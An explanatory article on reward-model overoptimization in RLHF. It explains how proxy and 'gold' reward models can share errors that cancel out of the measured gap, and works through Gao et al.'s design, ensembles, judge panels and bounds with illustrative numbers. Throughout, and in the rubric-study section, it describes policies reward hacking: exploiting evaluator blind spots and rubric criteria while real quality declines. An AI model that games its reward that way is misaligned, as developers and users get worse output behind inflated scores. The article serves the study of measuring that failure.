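# Shared blind spots between proxy and gold reward models

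## How a gold reward model stands in for human judgement, and what it can share with the proxy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write responses people prefer. People cannot rate every response the model writes during training, so developers first train a second model, the reward model, to predict which responses people would like. They then train the language model, called the policy, to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Reward models make mistakes, and a policy optimized hard enough drifts towards responses that exploit those mistakes. Past some point, the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality of the responses falls, which is called overoptimization.

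Measuring overoptimization requires a standard of quality other than the reward model itself. Human ratings are the obvious choice, but they are expensive, and fitting a curve takes a great many of them. Many studies therefore replace the human raters with a second reward model, usually a larger one. The policy trains against the first model, called the proxy reward model, and the second model's scores are treated as the truth, so it is called the gold reward model. The method works only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. If both overrate the same response, it counts as a success even though a person would have judged it bad. How often that happens depends on what the two models have in common.

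### Training a reward model on pairs of responses

Most of this work uses the method from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT from its earlier model GPT-3. The team hired 40 contractors to write examples of good responses and fine-tuned GPT-3 on those examples. The contractors then ranked several responses to the same prompt, and the team trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, the team trained the policy to raise the reward model's score.

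A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. It learns that number from pairs, each consisting of a response that a person chose and one that the person rejected. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. If r₁ and r₂ are the scores of two responses to one prompt, then

probability that a person prefers response 1 = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))).

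When two responses have equal scores, each has a one-half probability of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's probability to about 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the model's weights to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, which pushes the chosen response's score above the rejected one's. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a useful approximation of human preferences.

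The formula uses only the differences between scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues point out in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that adding any constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change the fit. Two reward models can therefore agree on every comparison and still give very different scores, so a researcher has to put the scores on a common scale before subtracting one from the other.

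Developers almost never train a reward model from scratch. They take a pretrained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with a small layer that outputs a score. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, divide the result into the pretrained network, which turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers that represents them, and the new layer, which turns that list into a reward. Training on preference data sets the new layer and adjusts the pretrained network, but most of the distinctions the model can make in a text come from pretraining. Two reward models built from the same pretrained model therefore start with the same representation of every response.

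Human labels are an imperfect measure of human judgement. In the data for OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons and with the researchers on about 73%, where guessing would give 50%. Taking the majority of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. A reward model that predicted individual labels perfectly would still disagree with the researchers fairly often. Ouyang and colleagues also state that their procedure aligns the model with the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and themselves. So a reward model trained directly on human choices already differs somewhat from human judgement in general, before any other model learns from it.

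### Optimizing a policy against the reward model

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to use a reward model, and it doesn't change the policy's weights. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Raising n applies more optimization pressure, because the top-scoring response is chosen from a larger pool that contains more unusual responses.

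In reinforcement learning, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Thousands of these steps can move the policy far from where it started, so developers often reduce the reward by a penalty that grows with the distance.

Researchers usually measure how far the optimized policy has moved from the initial policy by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each response, they compute the ratio of its probability under the optimized policy to its probability under the initial policy. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the optimized policy's responses, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. For best-of-n sampling, researchers use the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, so raising n from 1,000 to 60,000 increases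 the KL divergence only from about 6 to about 10.

### The design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) built the experiment that later studies copied or varied. They worked at OpenAI in the InstructGPT setting.

1. They took the reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project and declared its score to be the ground truth. This is the gold model. People had supplied its training labels, but no people took part after this point.
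2. A policy, in most runs with 1.2 billion parameters, wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts.
3. The gold model scored both responses in each pair, and the response with the higher score went down as the preferred one, every time and without noise. This gave 100,000 labelled comparisons, of which the researchers held back 10% for validation.
4. They trained proxy reward models on these comparisons. The proxies had the GPT-3 architecture, like the gold model, and ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
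5. They optimized the policy against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or by PPO, and scored the resulting responses with both the proxy and the gold model.

Afterwards they shifted every model's scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and rescaled the gold scores to a variance of one.

The proxy score rose throughout. The gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n sampling Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with

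R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized and the initial policy. The coefficient α sets how fast true reward rises at the start and β how fast the gains erode. Setting the slope α − 2βd to zero puts the peak at d = α/2β, where the gold score is α²/4β. (The caption to the paper's plot of predicted maximum scores gives α/2β, which is the position of the peak and not its height.) The score returns to its starting value at twice that distance, d = α/β.

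With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, where it is 1.25 standard deviations above the initial policy's. Best-of-n sampling reaches this peak at n of about 1,400, but it would need some 200 billion responses per prompt to reach d = 5, where the whole gain is lost. Best-of-n sampling therefore applies fairly gentle pressure. Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further, and for it the researchers found a slightly different form, R(d) = d(α − β log d), with its own coefficients.

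Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results when they ran the experiment out to n = 60,000. They also found that α and β change smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count, and that larger proxies and more data gave higher gold scores with less decline. Proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

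An experimenter can observe the measured gap, which is the proxy score minus the gold score, but would like to know the true gap, which is the proxy score minus actual quality. Gao and colleagues interpret the measured gap as the shortfall between predicted and actual reward, and hence as a sign of how far the policy has exploited the proxy. This interpretation holds by definition in their setup, because actual reward there is the gold model's score.

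An appendix example from Gao and colleagues uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and a proxy with 12 million parameters. At n = 10 the winning response is "A sponge", the correct answer, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 the winner is a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The experiment is designed to detect this kind of overoptimization. At n = 30,000 the winner is a statement about potholes as a structural vulnerability that lets water in and damages passing vehicles. Its proxy score is 0.95 and its gold score is 0.55, slightly above the gold score for "A sponge", so the experiment would miss this kind of error. Gao and colleagues warn that single questions are much less regular than averages, and one riddle can't establish how often such cases occur.

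Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use the same design in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* to study how far one can safely optimize given a certain number of labelled comparisons. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama reward model label up to 300,000 pairs and trained Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. The peak gold score grew like the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, with a close fit (R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy without label noise). They conclude that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, since a larger budget risks overoptimization. Both quantities in that rule come from the gold model's labels and scores, and the paper leaves a test with human preferences to future work.

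### Three roles under one name

Researchers use "gold", or a near synonym, for models that do quite different jobs.

In this design, the gold model writes the labels from which the proxy learns and also scores the final responses. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used it with open models to test whether several proxies together resist overoptimization better than one. Zhang and colleagues also used it in the part of their study that tracks proxy and gold scores. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example of how researchers choose the gold model. For a summarization task with small policies, Skywork-Reward, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, supplied all the preference data and evaluation scores. For larger policies, the researchers switched to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano,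 reasoning that the gold model has to be more capable than the proxy. That requirement is reasonable, but meeting it doesn't ensure that the gold model agrees with people.

Other researchers use the larger model only as a scorer, not to label the proxies' training data. Eisenstein and colleagues trained their proxies and a larger model, T5-XXL, on the same human preferences. The case for treating T5-XXL as the gold model is that it predicts held-out human choices better than the proxies do, but the margin varies a good deal by task. On summaries of Reddit posts, T5-XXL matched the human choice 79.5% of the time, against 71.4% for the best size of proxy. On conversations with a helpful assistant, the figures were 71.5% and 69.2%. Some of the remaining error is noise in the human labels, which no model could predict. Even so, a lead of about two points is weak grounds for judging the proxies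 by T5-XXL's scores as if those scores were the truth.

The remaining stand-in for human judgement is a judge, a general-purpose language model prompted to grade a response or choose between two. It needs no preference data of its own. Eisenstein and colleagues used one as a second check, Google's PaLM-2-Large, which had not been exposed to their reward data. They showed it each pair in both orders, because judges tend to favour a response for its position, and took a majority vote over repeated samples. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used three judges from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and relied on their consensus to decide whether a response met each criterion. They call this panel "a stronger reference, not ground truth", a more modest claim than "gold" suggests.

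The gold model's role affects how errors can arise. If it labels the proxy's training data, the proxy learns its preferences. If it was trained on the proxy's data, it may have learned the same quirks. A prompted judge has neither connection to the proxy, but it has tendencies from its own pretraining and follows its instructions.

### What proxy and gold can have in common

A shared error is the part of the scoring error that two evaluators make on the same response in the same direction. Four kinds of overlap between the proxy and gold reward models can produce it.

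Proxy and gold reward models from the same pretrained family usually share an architecture and much of their pretraining text. Gao's proxies and gold model all have the GPT-3 architecture. Zhang and colleagues paired proxies from LLaMA-7B with gold models from the 13-billion-parameter versions of the same family. If pretraining leaves both models poor at telling a correct medical claim from a fluent false one, both will tend to overrate the false one, and a larger gold model will help only if its size fixes that weakness. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models differed more on optimized outputs when only the random seed for pretraining changed than when only the seed for fine-tuning changed.

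Two reward models trained on the same human choices also learn the same accidental patterns in them. If labellers in one dataset happened to favour long answers, both models will probably favour long answers, even on prompts where no labeller would. Eisenstein and colleagues say the errors of their T5-XXL scorer and those of the proxies "might be correlated" for this reason, so they added the PaLM-2 judge. Splitting the data helps only partly. They describe an experiment in which Bai and colleagues (2022) trained two reward models on separate halves of a preference dataset, then used one to train a policy and the other to evaluate it. Both models had the same pretraining data, which Eisenstein and colleagues think may have led the experiment to understate reward hacking.

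This worry predates gold models. When OpenAI researchers first fine-tuned language models on human comparisons, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), they got both their training labels and their final evaluations from the same company's workers. They called this practice "perilous" and wrote that it showed the policy had learned to please those raters, but not that the raters' choices captured what the researchers cared about. They added that it gave the policy an incentive to exploit oddities in the labelling process. A gold model trained on the proxy's data creates the same problem, with a model in place of the raters.

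The gold model's scores can also determine the proxy's training labels, as in the Gao design. This is the most direct of the connections, and it works across model families. Aouad and colleagues used a Llama gold model and Qwen proxies, which had little pretraining in common, but the proxies learned about quality only from the gold model's choices. Zhang and colleagues went furthest in combining the connections. They trained the gold model on half of a human preference dataset, had it relabel that half, and trained the proxy on the result. Their proxy and gold model therefore share a model family and a set of prompts and responses, and the proxy also learns from the gold model's labels.

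Two evaluators from rival companies can make the same error if both follow the same flawed instructions. The clearest case is the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, in which each prompt comes with a rubric of weighted criteria. During training, a single model, the verifier, decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. A panel of three judges from three companies later grades with the same prompts, rubrics and arithmetic. The study does this deliberately, so that any gap between verifier and panel must come from the verifier misjudging individual criteria, but it also means that the panel cannot correct the rubric. After training with a strong verifier, judges with the rubric preferred the trained policy, while strong judges comparing responses without it preferred the original model. The trained policy had improved mostly on completeness and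 on criteria that check whether some item is present, while its factual correctness, conciseness and relevance had declined.

### Why the gold model's mistakes cannot count as mistakes

In the Gao design, the gold model labels the proxy's training data, so the proxy's agreement with people counts as an error wherever people and the gold model disagree. Suppose people would prefer response A to response B because B confidently states something false, but the gold model scores B higher. The pair enters the training data with B as the preferred response. The proxy's validation accuracy then rises if it learns to rank B above A and falls if it ranks A above B, as people would.

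With enough parameters and enough comparisons, the proxy will come to reproduce the gold model's ranking everywhere, including its ranking of confident falsehoods. The measured gap between the two scores then shrinks to zero, and the gold score rises with the proxy score for as long as the optimization runs. Meanwhile, the policy moves towards whatever the gold model overrates, so its responses could be getting worse by any human standard without either score falling.

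Adding label noise does not stop the proxy from learning the gold model's errors. Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the gold model's labels in some runs, to imitate the rate at which human annotators disagree. Zhang and colleagues sampled labels from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, then mislabelled a further 30% of pairs at random. This noise makes the proxy's task more realistic, but random flips fall equally on good and bad responses and average out with more data. The gold model departs from human judgement in the same direction whenever the same kind of response appears, so more data teaches the proxy those departures more thoroughly.

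The design is defensible because Gao and colleagues wanted to study optimization against a learned approximation of some process that generates labels, and the gold model is such a process. It is like a person with odd but perfectly consistent tastes. If proxies fail to capture those tastes in a way that varies regularly with their size and data, it is reasonable to expect them to fail to capture human tastes in a similar way. Coste and colleagues add that the gold model is normally made much larger than the proxy so that the proxy lacks the capacity to copy it, much as any finite network would fail to capture all of human preference.

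This defence supports the shape of the curve much better than its numbers. The claim that the true score rises and then falls applies to learned approximations in general, and nothing about the gold model's preferences makes it less likely to hold for people. The defence is weaker for the values of α and β, and so for the point at which to stop optimizing, because a GPT-3 proxy probably learns the noiseless preferences of a GPT-3 reward model more easily than those of 40 contractors who agree with one another about three times in four. If so, the peak for human judgement comes earlier than the peak on the plot, and a developer who stopped at the gold model's peak would have gone too far.

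Gao and colleagues name a further source of overoptimization, the mismatch between the labels and what people actually intend, such as when labellers choose options that only appear to match their intent. They write that this source "is not captured in the setting of this paper" and call that the main limitation of the work. In a forum post about the paper, leogao wrote that this mismatch plausibly contains most of the difficulty of outer alignment, the problem of giving an AI system an objective that matches what people want. A reply to the post distinguishes three gaps between a reward model and human intent: the model is less reliable on responses unlike its training examples, it fits its training data imperfectly, and the data itself reflects intent imperfectly. The synthetic design reproduces the first two gaps but not the third.

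They also caution that the results might not transfer to real settings "because there is substantial correlation between RMs" (reward models). They do not measure this correlation or work out which way it would bias the curves. In their design it has two sources, the shared architecture and the use of the gold model's labels to train the proxy, and the experiment cannot separate them. Later studies changed one or the other, as the following table shows.

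| Design | Proxy reward models | Gold model or evaluator | Source of the proxy's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3 architecture, 3M to 3B parameters | GPT-3 architecture, 6B (the InstructGPT reward model) | The gold model, without noise |
| Coste and colleagues | Pythia, 7M to 1.3B | 7B human-preference reward model from the AlpacaFarm project | The gold model, with 25% of labels flipped in some runs |
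| Zhang and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B for Reddit summaries, Vicuna-13B for assistant dialogue | The gold model, with 30% of pairs mislabelled at random |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | T5, 220M to 3B | T5-XXL trained on the same data, and PaLM-2-Large as a prompted judge | People, for Reddit summaries and assistant dialogue; the ANLI inference dataset for factual consistency |

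## What theory says: a shared error cancels out of the measured gap

Every design in the table produces two scores for each response, and the experimenter subtracts one from the other. To see what the subtraction removes, write q for the true quality of a response, meaning the score that noiseless human judgement would give it. Then

proxy score = q + e

gold score = q + g

where e is the proxy reward model's error on that response and g is the gold reward model's error. The true gap is therefore e, and the measured gap is

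(q + e) − (q + g) = e − g.

Subtracting the gold score from the proxy score removes quality, as intended, but it also removes any error the two models share. Suppose the proxy's error is e = c + u and the gold model's error is g = c + w, where c is the shared error and u and w are each model's own error. The true gap is then c + u, but the measured gap is u − w. If both models overrate a response by three points and make no other error on it, the true gap is three points and the measured gap is zero.

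The same cancellation happens in the variance, the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean:

Var(e − g) = Var(e) + Var(g) − 2 Cov(e, g).

The covariance, Cov(e, g), is positive when the two errors tend to go in the same direction. If c, u and w are independent of one another, the right-hand side reduces to Var(u) + Var(w), while the true gap has variance Var(c) + Var(u). Leaving out the shared error c lowers the variance of the measured gap, and including the gold model's own error w raises it. The measured gap varies less than the true gap whenever Cov(e, g) is more than half of Var(g). If the two models are equally accurate, this happens when the correlation between their errors is above one half.

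Most studies plot averages over many responses, which makes the gold model's independent error much less harmful. The average measured gap falls short of the average true gap by the average of g over the responses the policy ends up writing. If g is unrelated to what the proxy rewards, optimizing the proxy doesn't favour responses with a high g. The average of g is then close to zero in a large sample, so the experimenter only needs more responses to make up for a noisy gold model. If g is positively correlated with e, optimizing the proxy also selects responses that the gold model overrates, and a larger sample doesn't correct this.

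### An illustration with 100 candidates

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A policy writes 100 responses to a prompt, and their true quality q has variance 1. The proxy and gold models share an error c with variance 0.5, and the proxy has a further error u, also with variance 0.5. The gold score is therefore q + c, and the proxy score is q + c + u. The variables q, c and u are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The user receives the response with the highest proxy score.

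The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. By symmetry, this is half the expected distance between the largest and smallest draws, which *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives as 5.015 standard deviations. The proxy score has variance 2, so its standard deviation is 1.41 and the winner's expected proxy score is 3.55.

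Gao and colleagues use a formula for what they call regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Selection on a sum of independent normal components raises each component in proportion to its variance. Quality supplies half of the proxy's variance, so it accounts for 1.77 of the winner's score of 3.55, and c and u account for 0.89 each. The true gap between the proxy score and quality is c + u, or 1.77. The measured gap between the proxy and gold scores is only u, or 0.89, because both scores include c. The gold score is 2.66, so an experimenter who trusts it would overestimate the policy's improvement by half.

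*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a general formula for how far the best-measured candidate's score overstates its true value: (1 − reliability) × the standard deviation of the measurement × the expected maximum. Reliability is the share of the measurement's variance that reflects true value. Here the formula gives 0.5 × 1.41 × 2.51, again 1.77.

If we replace the single proxy with the average of five, each with its own independent u and all with the same c, the variance of the proxies' own errors falls from 0.5 to 0.1, while the variance of c stays at 0.5. The next table gives the expected scores of the winning response, and its last column shows the limit of very many proxies.

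| | One proxy | Mean of five | Mean of very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy score | 3.55 | 3.17 | 3.07 |
| Gold score | 2.66 | 2.97 | 3.07 |
| True quality | 1.77 | 1.98 | 2.05 |
| Measured gap | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0 |
| True gap | 1.77 | 1.19 | 1.02 |

Going from one proxy to five cuts the measured gap by 78% but the true gap by only 33%. Always choosing the truly best response would give a quality of 2.51. Selection with one proxy loses 29% of the possible gain, selection with five loses 21%, and no number of proxies of this kind gets the loss below 18%. These percentages agree with a formula in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), in which the lost fraction depends only on the ratio of error variance to quality variance. In the last column the measured gap is zero, so an experimenter would wrongly conclude that the ensemble had eliminated reward hacking.

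Raising the number of candidates multiplies every figure in a column by the same factor, so the gold model overstates the gain by 50% at both n = 10 and n = 10,000, and quality never declines. Gao and colleagues note that if this were the only effect, the gold score would always rise with the proxy score. In their experiments it falls, so something else must cause the fall.

### An illustration in which quality falls

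Gao and colleagues' explanation is that optimization pushes responses off-distribution, where the proxy's training no longer constrains it, which they call extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy learns that longer is better without limit, even though more words stop helping past some length. They report seeing this in other InstructGPT experiments, where optimized policies wrote very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

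A second set of invented numbers shows what a shared error does here. Let z be the amount by which the policy has increased some feature such as length, starting from zero, and let

true quality = 2z − z²

gold score = 2z − z²/2

proxy score = 2z.

All three agree closely for small z. The proxy has learned that the feature is good but not that too much of it is bad. The gold model has learned that too much is bad but penalizes the excess half as strongly as people would.

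| z | Proxy score | Gold score | True quality | Measured gap | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 1.5 | −3 | 4.5 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | −8 | 8 | 16 |

True quality peaks at z = 1, but the gold score keeps rising until z = 2, where true quality has fallen back to its starting value of zero. A developer who stopped training at the gold score's peak would therefore have a policy no better than the initial one. This problem would not be visible in the plot, because the gold score rises and then falls as usual and the measured gap widens steadily, though it is only half the size of the true gap.

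With z in place of the distance d, the gold and true curves have the form d(α − βd), which Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n sampling. Both curves have α = 2, but β is 1 for true quality and one half for the gold score, so the gold score peaks at twice the distance. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart, so an off-distribution error common to both models would make β too small. The shared error in the first illustration affects α instead. When proxy scores grow in proportion to d, Gao and colleagues interpret the difference between the proxy's slope and α as the amount of regressional Goodhart. A shared error like c would raise α and shrink that difference.

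The damage rises steeply as the gold model shares more of the proxy's error. Suppose the gold model applies a fraction θ of the correct penalty, so that its score is 2z − θz². This score peaks at z = 1/θ, and the quality lost by stopping there instead of at the true peak is (1/θ − 1)². With nine tenths of the penalty, the loss is about 1% of the best achievable gain, and with eight tenths it is 6%. With half, the whole gain is lost, and with less than half the policy ends up worse than it began. In this example, therefore, a gold model that shares a little of the proxy's error is nearly as useful as a perfect one.

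### The effective number of judges

In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, a preprint from August 2026, Afrin and Shihab work out the theory for a panel of any number of judges, which can be reward models or prompted language models. They first put the judges' scores on a common scale, using data reserved for that purpose. They then write each judge's score as the sum of true quality, an offset for the prompt, and an error that depends on the response. The offset doesn't affect which response wins, because it is the same for every response to a given prompt. The error can affect which response wins, and it is the only part of the score that optimization can exploit within a prompt.

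Suppose that each of J judges has errors of variance σ², and that the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The variance of the panel's average error is then

σ² (1/J + ((J − 1)/J) ρ).

The first term shrinks as the panel grows and the second tends to σ²ρ. Dividing σ² by this variance gives the effective number of judges,

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ),

which is the number of independent judges whose average would be equally reliable. In the first illustration each proxy has error variance 1, half of it shared, so ρ is 0.5. Five such proxies are worth 1.67 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than 1/ρ, or two.

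Afrin and Shihab trace the formula to survey sampling, where people from the same village give less information than the same number of people chosen at random. Clemen and Winkler (1985) had also studied the problem for expert forecasts. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, they showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller set of independent ones and called the upper bounds "remarkably low". *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a mean error correlation of only 0.206 among ten language-model judges on one benchmark, but this was enough to make them equivalent to 3.51 independent judges.

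### Why disagreement reveals only errors that are not shared

Researchers often use disagreement within a panel as a warning that its scores are unreliable. Afrin and Shihab measure it by the average squared distance of the judges' scores from the panel's mean. If every judge's error is a shared part c plus an independent part u, and prompt offsets are the same for all judges, then

variance of the panel's average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

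expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) Var(u).

The shared error c adds to the error variance of the panel's average but not to the judges' disagreement. Suppose one panel of four judges has Var(c) = 0.9 and Var(u) = 0.1, where u is each judge's independent error, and another panel of four has Var(c) = 0 and Var(u) = 1. The first panel's disagreement is 0.075 and the second's is 0.75, yet the first panel's average has 3.7 times the error variance of the second's. Filtering out responses on which the judges disagree would mostly remove errors that averaging already reduces.

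A proxy and a gold model form a panel of two judges, whose disagreement is one quarter of the squared difference between their scores. The measured gap is therefore a measure of disagreement, so an error that both models share cancels out of it too.

Afrin and Shihab then prove that no other use of the scores can recover the shared error. They take any function h of the prompt and response that averages zero over the candidates, add it to true quality, and subtract it from every judge's error. Each judge's score is the sum of true quality, that judge's error and an offset, so no score changes, and neither does anything computed from the scores. But the shared error does change, so the same scores are consistent with different amounts of shared error.

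In the first illustration, setting h = c turns a world in which people care about q and every model has an error c into one in which people care about q + c and the gold model is exactly right. The best-of-100 winner is worth 1.77 to people in the first world and 2.66 in the second. Every proxy and gold score is the same in both, so the experimenter can't use the scores to tell the worlds apart, however many prompts they run.

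The proof leaves two ways to recover quality, either with an outside measurement, such as human ratings or an exact checker, or by assuming a structure for the errors. CARE, a method that Afrin and Shihab discuss, takes the second approach and assumes a particular statistical model of quality and the confounding factors that judges share. Such an assumption may be reasonable, but the scores can't rule out every alternative to it.

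### How much a search can gain from errors

The variance of the average error describes a typical candidate, whereas best-of-n sampling picks an unusual one. Afrin and Shihab's main theorem covers a search that draws K candidates (the n of best-of-n) and keeps the one with the highest average score. It assumes that the panel's average error is sub-Gaussian, meaning that large errors are no more common than a normal distribution with some variance v would allow. Leaving aside the prompt offset, the average overstatement of the winner's quality is then at most

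√(2v log K),

and the winner's quality falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice that, on average.

To prove the first bound, let z₁ to z_K be the errors of the K candidates. For any positive λ, exp(λ × the largest z) is at most the sum of exp(λz) over the candidates. Taking averages and logarithms, and using the sub-Gaussian assumption, shows that the largest error is on average at most (log K)/λ + λv/2. This expression is smallest at λ = √(2 log K / v), where it equals √(2v log K). The winner's error can't exceed the largest error, so the bound holds for the winner too. For the second bound, a worse candidate can beat the best one only if its error is higher by at least as much as its quality is lower. That difference in errors can't exceed the largest error minus the smallest.

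Because of the logarithm, the bound grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from 100 to 10,000 raises it by 41%. Adding judges lowers v, but only down to the variance of the shared error. By the argument in the previous section, nobody can learn that variance from the judges' scores.

In the first illustration, with one proxy and 100 candidates, the true gap is 1.77 against a bound of 3.03, and the lost quality is 0.73 against a bound of 6.07. The bounds are loose partly because they use √(2 log K), which *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* calls "hopelessly inaccurate in small samples" as an estimate of the largest draw. Afrin and Shihab show that the largest error does grow at this rate when errors are independent and normal, but they don't claim the same for the winner's error or for lost quality.

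The effect of optimizing a proxy depends on how often it makes very large errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if the errors are independent of quality and light-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast, relaxing the KL penalty on the policy can raise quality without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying very close to the initial policy and being no better than it. Such a policy occasionally produces an extremely overrated response and otherwise behaves like the initial policy.

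They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores from the 7-billion-parameter Starling model on 16,000 responses by Llama 7B-chat were approximately normal, but its scores on random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for token sequences with very high scores and found none high enough to matter. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in reward, while its KL divergence from Llama would exceed 13 nats. These results are encouraging, but they infer the tails of the errors from the tails of the scores. They also write that the independence of error and quality "seems to be violated in practice". If a proxy did have a heavy-tailed error and the gold model shared it, both models would give very high scores to the same outputs, and the measured gap would stay small.

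The other assumption is that errors still average zero as the search proceeds, given everything that has happened so far. Under this condition, Afrin and Shihab extend the bound to searches that use earlier scores to choose each new candidate. They warn that repeated policy training can break the condition by moving the policy to regions where the calibration fails. This happens in the second illustration, where the proxy's error is z² and grows with every step. The bound therefore covers best-of-n sampling and similar searches, but gives no guarantee for reinforcement learning.

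### When the gold model has errors of its own

The theorems require an estimate of each judge's error, which researchers in practice get by subtracting a stronger model's score from the judge's score. Afrin and Shihab show that if the stronger model is right on average but noisy, the judges appear to share an error that is actually the stronger model's. Each judge's estimated error is e − g, where e is the judge's own error and g is the stronger model's, which is the same for every judge. If g is independent of the judges' errors and has variance τ², it adds τ² to the variance of every judge's estimated error and to the covariance of every pair. The judges' disagreement stays the same, because subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change the differences between them.

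If the gold model's error is correlated with the judges' errors, the bias can go the other way. Let judge j have error c + uⱼ, and let the gold model have error g = λc + w, where λ is the fraction of the shared error that it repeats. For two judges i and j, with the u's, w and c independent,

Cov(eᵢ − g, eⱼ − g) = (1 − λ)² Var(c) + Var(w).

When λ = 0, which is Afrin and Shihab's case, the estimate equals the true shared variance plus the gold model's noise. When λ = 1, the judges' shared error cancels out and only the gold model's noise remains. For values in between, the estimate is too low whenever Var(w) is less than λ(2 − λ)Var(c). For four judges with Var(c) = Var(u) = 0.5, the estimated effective number of judges depends heavily on the gold model.

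| Gold model's error | Apparent shared variance | Apparent effective number of four judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Independent noise, variance 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.33 |
| The shared error c, no noise | 0 | 4 |
| The shared error c, plus noise of variance 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

The third row is the dangerous one, because an audit would certify that the four judges are independent when they share the same flaw. In the last row, the audit reaches the correct figure by accident, because the gold model's noise makes up for the error the audit missed.

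Afrin and Shihab's remedy for noise is to use two gold models, or "anchors", with errors g₁ and g₂. They estimate the panel's errors against each anchor separately and take the covariance between the two sets of estimates instead of the variance of either one. With ē for the panel's average error,

Cov(ē − g₁, ē − g₂) = Var(ē) − Cov(ē, g₁) − Cov(ē, g₂) + Cov(g₁, g₂).

If the anchors' errors are uncorrelated with each other and with the panel's errors, the last three terms are zero and the formula gives the correct variance. The correction removes noise, but it assumes that no errors are shared. If both anchors also make the error c, the formula returns only Var(u)/J, which is 0.125 for the four judges above, while their true error variance is 0.625. If the anchors share an error that the panel lacks, the estimate is too high.

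Afrin and Shihab acknowledge this, and say that the construction is most credible when the anchors work by different mechanisms, such as an exact checker and a held-out judge. Two related language models would be a poor choice. But with an exact checker, g₁ is zero, and the variance measured against the checker alone is already correct. A second anchor adds only its possible correlation with the panel. The correction is therefore most useful where no exact checker exists, which is also where its assumptions are hardest to verify.

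### The audits

Afrin and Shihab first checked their algebra on simulated scores with normally distributed errors, varying the panel from one to eight judges, the correlation from 0 to 0.9, and the search from 2 to 32 candidates. Across 120 combinations, with 50,000 simulated prompts each, no average exceeded its bound, and lost quality never exceeded 12% of its bound. In a separate simulation with a true error variance of 0.625, estimates from a single noisy anchor rose as high as 1.63 as its noise increased, while estimates from two independent anchors stayed at about 0.62. The simulation draws the two anchors' errors independently, so it can't show whether real anchors' errors are independent.

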